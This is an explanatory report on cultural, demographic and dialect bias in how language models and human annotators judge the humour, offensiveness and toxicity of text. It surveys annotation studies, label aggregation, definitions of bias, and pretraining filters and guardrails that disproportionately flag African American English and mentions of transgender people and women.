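# Cultural, social and demographic bias in language-model judgements of humour and offensiveness

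## What does it mean to call a verdict on a joke or an insult biased?

A large language model is a program that produces and classifies text using patterns from an enormous body of earlier text. Most people know these models as chatbots such as ChatGPT, but companies and researchers also use them as judges. A model may score a joke for funniness, mark a comment for removal from a forum, or refuse a request for a joke about some group. People disagree about all of these cases, partly along lines of age, gender, ethnicity, religion and country. A model that gives everyone the same answer will therefore agree with some people more than with others. When its answers tend to agree more with particular groups, critics call the model biased.

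A verdict can be called biased because the model reflects one group's taste, misreads one group's way of talking, or changes its answer when only a name changes. Fixing one of these faults may leave the others unchanged or make them worse. Whether a verdict is biased also depends largely on what the model was asked to detect.

### Offensive, toxic and hateful text

Researchers use the basic terms loosely. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) lists about a dozen that they often conflate, including "abusive", "profanity", "misogyny" and "sarcasm".

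Offensive text provokes disgust or emotional discomfort in somebody who reads it, so two readers can disagree about whether a text is offensive and each be right about their own reaction. The usual definition of toxic text comes from Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments, and covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable remarks that are likely to make people leave a discussion. Hate speech must target people as members of a group. *Subjective Isms?* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat, 2024) cites the United Nations definition, under which hate speech attacks or demeans people "on the basis of who they are".

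Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe Google's Perspective API as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. The service will stay active only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Many published toxicity figures are therefore scores from one company's tool, and after that date nobody will be able to rerun it to check them.

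A comment can meet the definitions of "offensive" and "toxic" without meeting that of "hateful". In *"HOT" ChatGPT*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2023) gave gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023, a definition of each term and asked for a yes or no for each comment, with an explanation. One comment told another user that their basic intelligence was extremely low. The model labelled it offensive and toxic but not hateful, because the insult was aimed at one person and not at a group. The human labels also overlapped only partly. Five crowd workers in the United States judged each of 3,481 social media comments, and Li and colleagues took the majority answer. Of the 803 comments labelled toxic, 622 were also labelled offensive and 181 were not. Only 263 comments received all three labels.

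The distinction between offence and hate matters most for bias because it determines whether people who disagree can both be right. Cercas Curry and colleagues argue that offence is personal and hate is not. An American is more likely than a European to take offence at a burning American flag, and neither reaction is wrong. But whether a sentence carries a sexist stereotype is, on their account, a fact about the culture and period in which it was written. "Women need to be protected" may offend few readers and still be sexist. If a minority with experience of misogyny recognises the sexism and the majority does not, the majority is wrong, and treating both answers as equally valid hides the error.

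Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, start from the opposite view that people hold diverse valid beliefs about what is hateful and that there is no single objective truth. The disagreement is over whether annotators who split on hate speech differ in their values or in their competence. Cercas Curry and colleagues are more convincing on coded stereotypes, which a reader can miss. But they don't test their argument experimentally, and they concede that recruiting people with the right experience for every text is probably impossible. Their account also ties hate to a culture's norms, so it offers no single answer for a model that serves many cultures.

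### Why a joke can be funny and offensive at once

Jokes make this harder, since many of them work by breaking a rule. *Who's Laughing Now?* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025) surveys several theories of humour, including the theory that we laugh because we feel superior and the theory that we laugh at whatever clashes with our expectations. The most useful one here is the benign-violation account from *Benign Violations* (McGraw and Warren, 2010). They propose that people find a situation funny when they see it as a breach of how the world ought to be and, at the same time, as harmless. A breach can seem harmless because another norm permits it, because it feels distant, or because the listener never cared much about the norm it breaks.

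In one experiment, students read about a church that raffled off a Hummer, a large off-road vehicle, to attract new members. Churchgoers and non-churchgoers reported disgust at about the same rate (65% and 69%), but 62% of churchgoers were amused, compared with 92% of the others. Only 39 students read the church version, and the difference in amusement just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the percentages deserve little weight. Still, the pattern suggests that both groups saw the breach but differed in how much it mattered to them. Students were often amused and disgusted at once, so "funny" and "offensive" cannot be two ends of one scale, and a low offence score does not show whether a joke works.

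Disparagement humour causes most of the trouble. The psychologist Thomas Ford, writing in The Conversation, defines it as an attempt to amuse by denigrating a social group or its representatives. Such a joke carries a hostile message and a second message that the hostility doesn't count because it is only a joke. *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor* (Ford and Ferguson, 2004) presents a theory based on how the second message affects an audience.

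Ford and Ferguson's main evidence is an experiment in which Ford gave people sexist jokes, plain statements with the same sexist content, or neutral jokes. Everyone then read about a supervisor who patronises a new female employee. Participants who were already hostile towards women tolerated the supervisor more after the sexist jokes than after the statements or the neutral jokes, but participants low in hostility did not. Pretests had found the jokes and the statements equally sexist, so content alone cannot explain the result. Such jokes also don't seem to create new prejudice in listeners. Ford and Ferguson cite three experiments by other researchers in which only one of 83 analyses found any effect of disparaging jokes on stereotypes or attitudes. They argue that the joke instead changes the listener's sense of what the people around them will tolerate.

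If they are right, a joke can do harm even if nobody who hears it takes offence. A model that predicts offence accurately would not flag that joke.

### What a model's verdict looks like

The simplest verdict is a rating. One commenter in Li and colleagues' data swore at masks and then more strongly at Covid, and gpt-3.5-turbo scored the comment 0.2 for hateful, 0.7 for offensive and 0.8 for toxic. The model's scores did not correlate well with the number of crowd workers who objected to a comment, so the 0.7 can't be read as the share of people who would object to this one.

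A moderation flag turns the judgement into a yes or no. The flagging threshold is how hateful or offensive a text must be before a given rater, human or model, marks it. Two raters may rank a hundred comments in the same order and still disagree about whether to flag many of them, because one has a lower threshold. A forced yes or no also hides doubt. When Li and colleagues asked gpt-3.5-turbo the crowd workers' question without requiring a bare yes or no, it gave an unclear reply about offensiveness for 850 of the 3,481 comments.

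Rankings have no threshold, so a large language model that scores or ranks texts in place of human raters, known as an LLM judge, can place one joke above another without labelling either as bad. Jokes in a style that the judge undervalues will keep ranking last. Refusals are even harder to examine because they come with no score. If a model refuses to write a joke about one group, any bias shows only when somebody asks for the same joke about a different group.

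### How ten answers become one label

To train and test a model, developers need examples labelled by people, who are called annotators. Several annotators usually judge each text, and researchers combine their answers into a gold label by majority vote or averaging. Disaggregated labels are the annotators' individual answers.

Suppose ten people rate a joke, seven from group A and three from group B. One member of A and all three members of B find it offensive. The vote is six to four against "offensive", so the gold label is "not offensive". That label matches the judgement of six of the seven members of A (86%) and none of the members of B. The finished dataset records the joke the same way as one that all ten people found harmless.

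The label depends on who votes. If there were five people from each group, and each group took offence at the same rate as before, we would expect between five and six of the ten votes to be "offensive", and the label would flip without anyone changing their mind.

Common practices in building datasets make such bias difficult to detect. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, examined 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse in 36 languages. Forty-eight used a simple majority vote. Nine discarded the texts on which annotators disagreed, which removes the cases at issue here. Seventy-eight gave no information about who the annotators were, and 23 did not define what the annotators were supposed to find. A single label is even less reliable for humour. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, note that people often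 share no single ground truth about humour, so a model can give a plausible reading and be marked wrong.

The instructions to annotators matter as much as the voting. Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive guidelines, which invite the annotator's own view, from prescriptive guidelines, which impose a rule that everyone must apply. They tested the difference on 60 annotators, split at random into groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts:

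- One group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Any two annotators agreed on 74% of posts on average.
- Another group received detailed criteria for hate speech and had to apply them. Agreement rose to 94%.
- A control group received a short definition and nothing more. Agreement was 73%.

Some of this agreement would arise by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement, and the scores were 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15. A brief definition therefore did not improve agreement, and people who were given one relied on their own opinions.

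High agreement does not make a verdict fair. In the ten-person example, a detailed rule such as "mark any joke that relies on an ethnic stereotype" could make all ten people agree, but their answer would depend on who wrote the rule. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of rule can disregard minority beliefs, but they also note that people can read a written rule and object to it. Nobody can do that with a majority vote among strangers. Descriptive guidelines suit a researcher who wants to know what people think, provided the researcher keeps each person's label, because reducing the labels to a majority verdict discards the minority's views.

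### Three meanings of bias

**Unequal agreement** means that a model's verdicts match one group's labels better than another's. The ten-person joke is the extreme case, and no single verdict on it escapes the problem:

| Model's verdict | Agrees with A | Agrees with B | Agrees with all ten people | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not offensive | 86% | 0% | 60% | 43% |
| Offensive | 14% | 100% | 40% | 57% |

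Counting people favours "not offensive", while giving each group equal weight favours "offensive". The arithmetic cannot say which count is right.

**Unequal errors** concern the people who write the texts. A model has this fault if it makes more mistakes on one group's texts than on another's, for instance by flagging harmless posts that contain a reclaimed slur, a word that members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostile meaning. Mistakes are normally counted against the gold label, so a model that reproduced every gold label would make no errors on any group's texts, but it would still call the joke above "not offensive" and agree with no one in group B.

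**Identity sensitivity** means that the verdict changes when only an identity changes. Researchers look for it with an identity swap test, in which they change the speaker, the listener or the target of the text, keep everything else fixed, and compare the answers. A model that answered "not offensive" to everything would pass every swap but would not help group B.

Fixing one kind of bias can also create another. Suppose a model scores posts from 0 to 1 and flags anything above 0.5. It flags 5 of 100 harmless posts by members of A and 20 of 100 harmless posts by members of B, mostly because of a reclaimed slur. The developer raises the threshold for B to 0.7, which reduces B's false flags to 5 and makes the error rates on harmless posts equal. But the model now fails the swap test, because it flags a post that scores 0.6 if a member of A wrote it and not if a member of B did. It will probably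 also miss more hostile posts by members of B.

The conflict is greater for jokes, because people judge them partly by who tells them. Thai, Borgella and Sanchez found in three studies that people respond better to a disparaging joke when the teller belongs to the group it disparages. A model that matched those judgements would fail a test requiring the same verdict whenever only the speaker's group changes. Swapping the target raises a similar difficulty. Ford reports in The Conversation that jokes about Muslims and gay men increased discrimination against them, whereas jokes about terrorists and racists had no such effect. *The effect of disparagement humor on the acceptability of prejudice* supports the first of these findings with a study in Chile, where people found prejudice against gay men more acceptable after reading disparaging jokes. A developer could treat the two kinds of target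 differently to prevent that harm, or alike to apply the same rule to every group, and a failed swap test cannot show which is the better choice.

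## Do people of different backgrounds judge the same text differently?

On average they do, though usually by much less than in the ten-person example above. The size of the gap depends on the text and the question asked. In the United States, people's beliefs about race and speech predict their ratings of racist posts better than their gender or race does. Even people who share a region or a set of values disagree with each other almost as much as they do with outsiders.

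### Offence among annotators in the United States

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison of beliefs with identity in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They recruited 641 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and asked them all to rate how offensive and how racist the same 15 social media posts were. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five used African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at any group. Participants then answered questionnaires on seven attitudes, including racist beliefs and support for free speech.

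Beliefs had the strongest links with how racist people found the anti-Black posts:

| Annotator's characteristic | Link with rating the posts as racist |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = .53 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | r = −.47 |
| Conservative rather than liberal politics | r = −.44 |
| Woman rather than man | d = .34 |
| Black rather than White | not significant |

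A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. That share is about 33% for racist beliefs, about 19% for politics and, after converting d to r, about 3% for gender. These shares can't be added up, because racist beliefs and politics are related and their shares overlap.

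The 33% probably overstates how well beliefs predict ratings. The questions about racist beliefs cover denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities, and one of the posts asked "Where is white history month?" Someone who resents minorities and then rates that post as harmless has given much the same opinion twice. The figure also describes each person's average rating over five posts, which smooths out reactions to particular posts. The share would probably be smaller for a single post.

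Sap and colleagues also ran a study closer to how datasets are usually built, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people per post. People with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. Raters' gender, race and politics were not significantly linked to those ratings.

However, conservative participants in the 571-post study rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, and the difference was larger for posts containing a reclaimed slur. In the 15-post study, they also found swearing more offensive (r = .17). Black and White participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found African American English. Because conservatives have a higher threshold for anti-Black posts but a lower one for swearing, a developer can't correct for politics by moving one group's flagging threshold up or down for all posts.

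Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, used more ordinary material. Their dataset, POPQUORN, includes 1,500 Reddit comments, mostly borderline cases, and ratings from 262 people whose sex, age and race matched the US population. Each person rated 50 comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive), so each comment received about nine ratings. A regression then estimated how far the groups differed on the same comments:

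- Women rated comments 0.02 points lower than men, which is not a significant difference.
- Non-binary annotators rated them 0.24 points lower than men.
- Black annotators rated them 0.29 points higher than White annotators.
- People aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25, and people aged 25 to 29 rated them 0.19 points lower.
- Education made no significant difference.

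The gap between Black and White annotators is close to the one Sap and colleagues found for the offensiveness of anti-Black posts, where the averages were 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. The difference was roughly a quarter of a point in both studies, which used different texts and recruited annotators differently.

The results for smaller groups are less reliable. The regression accounts for some comments being worse than others, but not for some people being stricter than others. It therefore treats one person's 50 ratings as 50 independent pieces of evidence about their group, which makes chance differences look significant. Each of the ten age bands had only about 25people, and the estimates vary erratically between neighbouring bands. People aged 54 to 59 matched the youngest band, those aged 60 to 64 were far above it, and those over 65 were only slightly above it. A few unusually strict people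 could produce that pattern. The finding about non-binary annotators is even less reliable, since a sample of this size probably contained only a handful of them.

More ratings per text would help. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports ratings from 104 people in the United States who all judged the same 350 conversations, whereas most datasets use three to five people per text. In each conversation, somebody had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. There were 21 Asian, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 13 multiracial and 25 White annotators. "Unsafe" covered misinformation and political endorsements as well as hatred of a group, so the results are only partly about offence.

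Aroyo and colleagues found that which group of annotators agreed most among themselves depended on how agreement was measured. By a standard measure of reliability, Latino annotators agreed most. By the share of a group that chose its most popular answer, White annotators agreed most and multiracial annotators least. Claims that a community is united about what is offensive therefore need to be checked against how the researchers measured agreement.

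The DICES team recruited 123 people and removed 19 for poor work, including people who gave every conversation the same label. This is a sensible guard against carelessness, but it would also remove someone who sincerely judged every conversation safe. Such filters can exclude the people with the most extreme thresholds for flagging.

### Offence across world regions

Studies limited to Americans may understate how much people of different backgrounds disagree. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated the offensiveness of 40 English social media comments, from a pool of 4,554, on a five-point scale. At least three people from every region rated each comment. Half of the pool were comments that earlier annotators had tended to disagree about, 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion,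 and 10% expressed a moral sentiment.

Comments that mentioned social groups divided the regions most. For each comment, Davani and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the eight regions' majority verdicts, which measures how much the regions disagreed. It averaged .47 for comments that mentioned social groups, .41 for the previously contested comments and .31 for those chosen for moral content. If the verdicts are yes-or-no answers, a five-to-three split among the regions gives .48 and a seven-to-one split gives .33.

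Much of this apparently deep cultural divide could be noise. If exactly half the people in every region found a comment offensive, the regions would not differ. But with three annotators per region, each regional majority would be a coin toss, and eight coin tosses produce an average standard deviation of about .46. The measure therefore can't distinguish disagreement between regions from disagreement within them. Comments about social groups are clearly more contested than the others, but it is uncertain how much of that disagreement is between regions.

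One of the most divisive comments was a question about whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most people in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American samples found it offensive, while most in the samples from Oceania, East Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe did not. No familiar cultural divide on these issues groups North America with the Arab countries and Western Europe with sub-Saharan Africa. The pattern may be due to chance, or people may have taken offence for opposite reasons, some at the comment's condemnation of same-sex marriage and others at the practices it mentions.

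A better test compares agreement inside a region with agreement between that region and the rest. Davani and colleagues measured both on a scale that, like Fleiss' kappa, corrects for chance agreement:

| Region | Agreement within the region | Agreement with other regions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | .14 | .10 | 1.36 |
| North America | .14 | .11 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | .14 | .11 | 1.22 |
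| Arab countries | .13 | .11 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | .13 | .11 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | .12 | .10 | 1.15 |
| Indian cultural sphere | .10 | .10 | 1.04 |
| China and its cultural neighbours | .09 | .09 | 1.00 |

The top six ratios are significantly above 1, so people in those regions agree more with one another than with outsiders. But the difference is only a few hundredths, and agreement is low even among people in the same region. It is low partly because the comments chosen were contested.

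People who shared moral values did not agree with each other more reliably than people from the same region. Davani and colleagues also gave participants a 36-item questionnaire about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, and used the answers to sort them into six clusters regardless of region. One cluster had a ratio of 1.46, higher than any region's. The other five had ratios of 1.05 or less, and in one of them people agreed with outsiders more than with each other (0.75). The strong results for racist beliefs in the United States may therefore depend on using a questionnaire that closely matches the posts, rather than one about general moral values.

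D3CODE may understate cultural differences because its raters all read English well and judged comments from English-language sites. Ratings also differ between countries that share a language, as the hate-speech dataset CREHate shows for five English-speaking countries.

### How funny a joke is

People agree much more on whether something is a joke than on whether it is funny. In *SemEval-2021 Task 7*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) built the HaHackathon dataset from 8,000 Twitter posts and 2,000 short jokes. Twenty people in the United States rated each text, five from each of four age groups between 18 and 70. They judged whether the text was meant to be humorous, how funny it was and how offensive it was. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was .74 for whether the text was meant to be humorous, .52 for offensiveness and .12 for funniness.

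The study's design partly explains the two higher figures. Meaney and colleagues discarded 301 of 2,364 rating sessions because the annotator had failed to recognise enough obvious jokes, which guarantees some agreement about what a joke is. The offence ratings also cover many harmless texts, with 4,246 of the 10,000 receiving no offence rating above zero. But .12 is still very low agreement. Researchers who entered the HaHackathon competition had to predict each joke's average funniness, and when raters agree so little, the average reflects few individual readers' opinions.

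*Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) then compared the dataset's 1,821 annotators by gender and age. Men and women were equally good at recognising jokes, but men gave slightly higher funniness ratings. When a text's average rating from men is paired with an average from women, the men's is higher in 53% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. Each average covers roughly nine men or eleven women, and averaging removes much of the variation between individuals. The chance that a randomly chosen man gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen woman is therefore probably even closer to 50%.

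People aged 26 to 40 were the most likely to give high funniness ratings. Those aged 56 to 70 were the most likely to choose "I don't get it", and women chose it more often than men (7.4% against 5.8% of ratings of the short jokes). Such answers may partly measure how willing people are to admit confusion. In D3CODE, people in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they did not understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% in East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, yet it seems unlikely that Americans found English-language comments harder to follow.

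In HaHackathon, men and women differed most clearly in how offence affected their amusement. Men's funniness ratings were almost unrelated to how offensive they thought a joke was to a group or to people in general, and fell only when they were personally offended. Women gave lower funniness ratings with both kinds of offence, and the link was stronger among older women. This fits McGraw and Warren's benign-violation account, in which a violation amuses people who see it as harmless. More of the men may have seen an insult to somebody else as harmless. Across all annotators, though, the correlations with funniness were small, at −.13 for general offence and −.19 for personal offence.

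Meaney and colleagues also examined 40 texts on which men's and women's average ratings of general offence differed by at least 1.5 points. Women tended to object more to aggressive jokes and jokes about LGBT people, and men to jokes about religion. However, one of their examples, a joke set outside a gay bar, scored 2.4 for offence among men and 0.85 among women. Picking the widest gaps from thousands of texts, each rated by about ten men and ten women, will also turn up some large differences by chance.

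### Whether a reply is ironic

A reader who misses irony may take a joke for a sincere insult. For *EPIC*, Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues collected 3,000 short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in the English of Australia, Britain, India, Ireland and the United States. Seventy-four people from those countries judged whether the replies were ironic, with about five people per exchange. At least one person dissented on 66% of the exchanges. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) lists the corresponding rate as 69% for a hate-speech dataset and 46% for one on abusive language. More people labelled each text in EPIC than in the other two datasets, which made dissent more likely, so the comparison shows only that disagreement about irony is common.

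EPIC provides a real case similar to the ten-person example. Frenda and colleagues measured how well each person's answers matched the majority label, again correcting for chance. White annotators averaged .49 and Asian annotators .41, a significant difference, while women (.48) and men (.47) were almost equal. Group sizes probably explain part of the gap, because with 47 White annotators and 18 Asian ones, the majority will usually lean towards what White annotators think. The Indian participants may also have been unrepresentative, because the recruitment platform had nobody available in India and the researchers hired Indian nationals living elsewhere.

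*MultiPICo* (Casola, Frenda and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 18,778 exchanges in nine languages, with 506 annotators. Casola and colleagues gave each exchange a polarisation score, which is high when people agree within their own group but the groups disagree. The score is 0 if everybody calls a reply ironic, and 1 if two men call it ironic and two women do not. The corpus was later one of the datasets in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from annotators' disagreements.

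With only about five labels per exchange, a group often contains one person, who can't disagree with anybody else in it. Some polarisation would therefore appear even if the groups meant nothing. Casola and colleagues dealt with this by also dividing the annotators at random into groups of the same sizes. The scores for the English exchanges show how much the random groups account for:

| Annotators grouped by | Polarisation, real groups | Polarisation, random groups |
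|---|---|---|
| Generation | .25 | .21 |
| Ethnicity | .25 | .21 |
| Gender | .22 | .20 |
| Nationality | .26 | .25 |

Casola and colleagues conclude that age and student status are the most polarising characteristics, because the real score exceeded the random one by more than 10% in most languages. For generation, the absolute gap between the two scores was .04 or less in every language and zero in Dutch. Only 13 of the 506 annotators were baby boomers, so the corpus provides little evidence about older people's sense of irony.

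Nationality mattered more for some varieties of a language than for others. Among replies that most Indian annotators considered ironic, those in Indian English divided Indians from everyone else the most, scoring .50 compared with .35 to .39 for other varieties of English, as one would expect if Indians catch local irony that others miss. But the Irish disagreed most with everyone else over Australian replies, and Colombians' reading of Colombian replies was among the least divisive in the Spanish data. A shared dialect sometimes helps people recognise irony, but the corpus does not support a general rule.

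### What a group average says about one person

Several of these studies report statistically significant differences between groups whose own members disagree heavily. In an invented example, a thousand people from group A and a thousand from group B judge the same joke, and 60% of A and 52% of B find it offensive. If the groups were really alike, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand such surveys.

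Now try to guess one person's answer. For a member of A the best guess is "offensive", which is right 60% of the time. For a member of B the best guess is also "offensive", which is right 52% of the time. Someone who didn't know which group the person belonged to would make the same guess and be right just as often. Pairs of people tell the same story:

| Two people chosen at random | Chance that they disagree |
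|---|---|
| Both from A | 48.0% |
| Both from B | 49.9% |
| One from each | 49.6% |

The result is statistically significant mainly because the groups are large. With 50 people in each, the same difference could easily be due to chance. The gap still matters for decisions that affect many people, because the joke would offend 800 more people in a crowd of 10,000 from A than in a crowd of 10,000 from B. But it doesn't justify assuming that a particular member of A would object.

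The same reasoning applies to Sap and colleagues' 15-post study. If ratings follow a bell curve, guessing from gender alone whether a person's racism rating is above or below average would succeed about 57% of the time. Even guessing from the person's score for racist beliefs, the strongest predictor in the study, would succeed only about 69% of the time.

Much of the remaining variation comes from how individuals read an ambiguous text. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) had five native English speakers from the United States label each of 10,753 tweets as offensive or not, under the same guidelines. All five agreed on 43% of the tweets and split three to two on 28%. The researchers deliberately included many tweets on which a set of automatic classifiers disagreed, so an ordinary sample would probably divide people less. They also removed anyone who got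 too many clear cases wrong, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement. The tweets that split people three to two were often rhetorical questions, anger with no clear target, or remarks that were unclear without the earlier conversation. One example was "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)".

Demographics do help predict how much annotators will disagree about a text. Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, trained a language model to estimate this disagreement, using five datasets of subjective judgements. The estimates improved when the model also received details such as the annotators' gender, ethnicity and education. Such a model doesn't predict which label each annotator will choose, which is harder, but researchers have trained models for that too.

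None of these studies cleanly separates the variation due to demographics, values and individual differences. That would require many ratings per text, attitude scores for every annotator, and a statistical model with separate terms for text, person and group. The available results suggest that individual differences are the largest part. Davani and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Salminen and colleagues, whose title likewise states that the interpretation of online hate "varies by country, but more by individual".

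### Why findings about men and women conflict

Studies of offence give different answers about gender:

| Study | Texts | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues | Five anti-Black posts | How offensive is it? | Women higher (d = .32) |
| Pei and Jurgens | 1,500 mostly borderline Reddit comments | How offensive is it? | No significant difference |
| Meaney and colleagues | Jokes and humorous tweets | Does it target a group, or would it offend many people? | Men's average higher in 47% of pairs |
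| Meaney and colleagues | The same texts | Does it offend you, or hurt you on someone's behalf? | Men's average higher in 41% of pairs |

The texts are probably one cause. Sap and colleagues chose posts that were all hostile to the same group. A broad mix of Reddit comments may include some that women find more offensive and others that men find more offensive, and these differences would cancel out in an overall average. The opposite reactions to jokes about religion and about LGBT people in HaHackathon weakly suggest this, although chance may have exaggerated them.

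How much men and women differ also depends on what they are asked. HaHackathon provides the clearest evidence because the same people answered two questions about the same texts. The gap between men and women was much wider when they reported their own hurt than when they judged whether a text targets a group or would offend many people. A man who isn't hurt by a joke about women can still see that many people would be. Studies that ask only about offence in general may therefore miss much of the difference in how people feel.

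It is also unclear who answered the offence questions. According to the 2022 paper, only people who had already called a text humorous were asked them, but according to the 2021 paper, the offence ratings did not depend on this. If the 2022 paper is correct, a text's offence scores leave out anyone who found it too hateful to count as humour.

The two studies also differ in recruitment and analysis. Sap and colleagues selected people for racial and political diversity, and 59% of the participants in the 15-post study were liberal. Their gender comparison does not adjust for politics, so if the women were more liberal than the men, some of the apparent gender gap reflects politics. Pei and Jurgens matched their sample to the US population and adjusted for race, age and education.

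Guidelines can hide group differences altogether. Sap and colleagues gave annotators no definition of toxicity because they wanted personal reactions. They point out that many earlier hate-speech datasets used detailed definitions, and some used annotators chosen for their liberal views, both of which would reduce disagreement. Röttger and colleagues' experiment showed that detailed criteria can reduce it greatly. When annotators follow strict rules, similar labels from two groups show that both can apply the rules, but the groups may still feel quite differently about the text.

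## How does training data shape what a model finds offensive or funny?

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, most of it from the web. Developers may then train it on texts that annotators labelled, for instance as offensive or harmless. In preference tuning, they adjust the model towards the answers that human raters like best. At each stage, people decide which text to keep, how to label it or which answer is better, and those decisions can affect what the model calls offensive.

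A particular judgement is hard to trace to one of these decisions. The most convincing method is to train copies of a model on different data, keep everything else the same and compare the results. Training is expensive, so few researchers do this. Most studies show either that some data is skewed or that a finished model is, so the link between the two remains a plausible guess.

### What filters remove from pretraining text

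Raw web text contains a lot of spam, pornography and abuse, so developers filter it before training. One example is C4, a collection of 365 million English web pages used to train T5 and other language models. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined what C4's filters removed. One filter deleted every page that contained any word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list's original purpose was to stop a search engine from suggesting those words.

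The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

Deletion rates also differed by dialect:

| Dialect assigned to the page | Share the blocklist deleted | Share of the finished C4 |
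|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The list includes a reclaimed slur, which probably explains part of the gap. Words for sexual orientations were also more strongly associated with deletion than words for racial or ethnic groups. Dodge and colleagues read a small sample of the deleted pages and judged 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the sample was therefore material the list was meant to catch, but the filter also deleted pages about same-sex marriage and dating.

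The 42% figure depends on a dialect classifier that was trained on 60 million Twitter posts and works poorly on web pages. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English to check 1,054 texts that the classifier had picked out of C4. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those it scored above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. At least 12% of the texts that survived the blocklist shared passages with hip-hop lyrics. The blocklist clearly removed a disproportionate share of text that resembles African American English, but 42% is not a reliable estimate of the deletion rate for everyday Black speech.

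Without the blocklist, the share of C4 that the classifier assigns to African American English would rise only from 0.07% to 0.11%, so the blocklist is not the main reason why such text is scarce. Deas and colleagues found similarly low shares in other public collections. The highest was 0.18%, in a collection with relatively little filtering.

Many newer filters are trained models that score a page for toxicity, quality or the likelihood that it is English. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, and 13 gave lower average scores to African American English than to White Mainstream English, the variety that Americans usually treat as standard. Lower scores make deletion more likely, although how many pages a developer loses depends on the cut-off. The 13 included language filters. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019)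 cites a similar earlier finding that common language classifiers are more likely to misclassify African American English as non-English. C4 kept only pages that its language filter rated at least 99% likely to be English, so it could exclude a page that no filter had judged offensive.

Eleven of the 16 filters also gave higher scores to transcripts of African American speech than to tweets or hip-hop lyrics, but such transcripts are rare online.

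The data is also skewed towards the United States, where servers hosted about half the pages in a sample of C4. India hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures exaggerate the imbalance because websites often use servers abroad, but C4 probably still exposes a model to far more American jokes and insults than Nigerian ones.

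Removing the filters could bring back objectionable texts along with the missing ones. The three native speakers judged 29% of the African American English texts left in C4 inappropriate for a model to generate, and thought that 25% reinforced stereotypes. Both rates were higher in the version of C4 without the blocklist. However, the three barely agreed about which texts were inappropriate, and their agreement about stereotypes was no better than chance.

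### An audit of filters and guardrails in 2026

C4's blocklist is still relevant. In June 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested it alongside three other pretraining filters and three guardrails. A guardrail is a separate model that checks what people type into a chatbot and what the chatbot replies. The test material was sentences from the web that mentioned a gender or a place of origin. Four of the seven systems flagged mentions of transgender people and women much more often than mentions of cisgender people and men:

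| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge v0.1 | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

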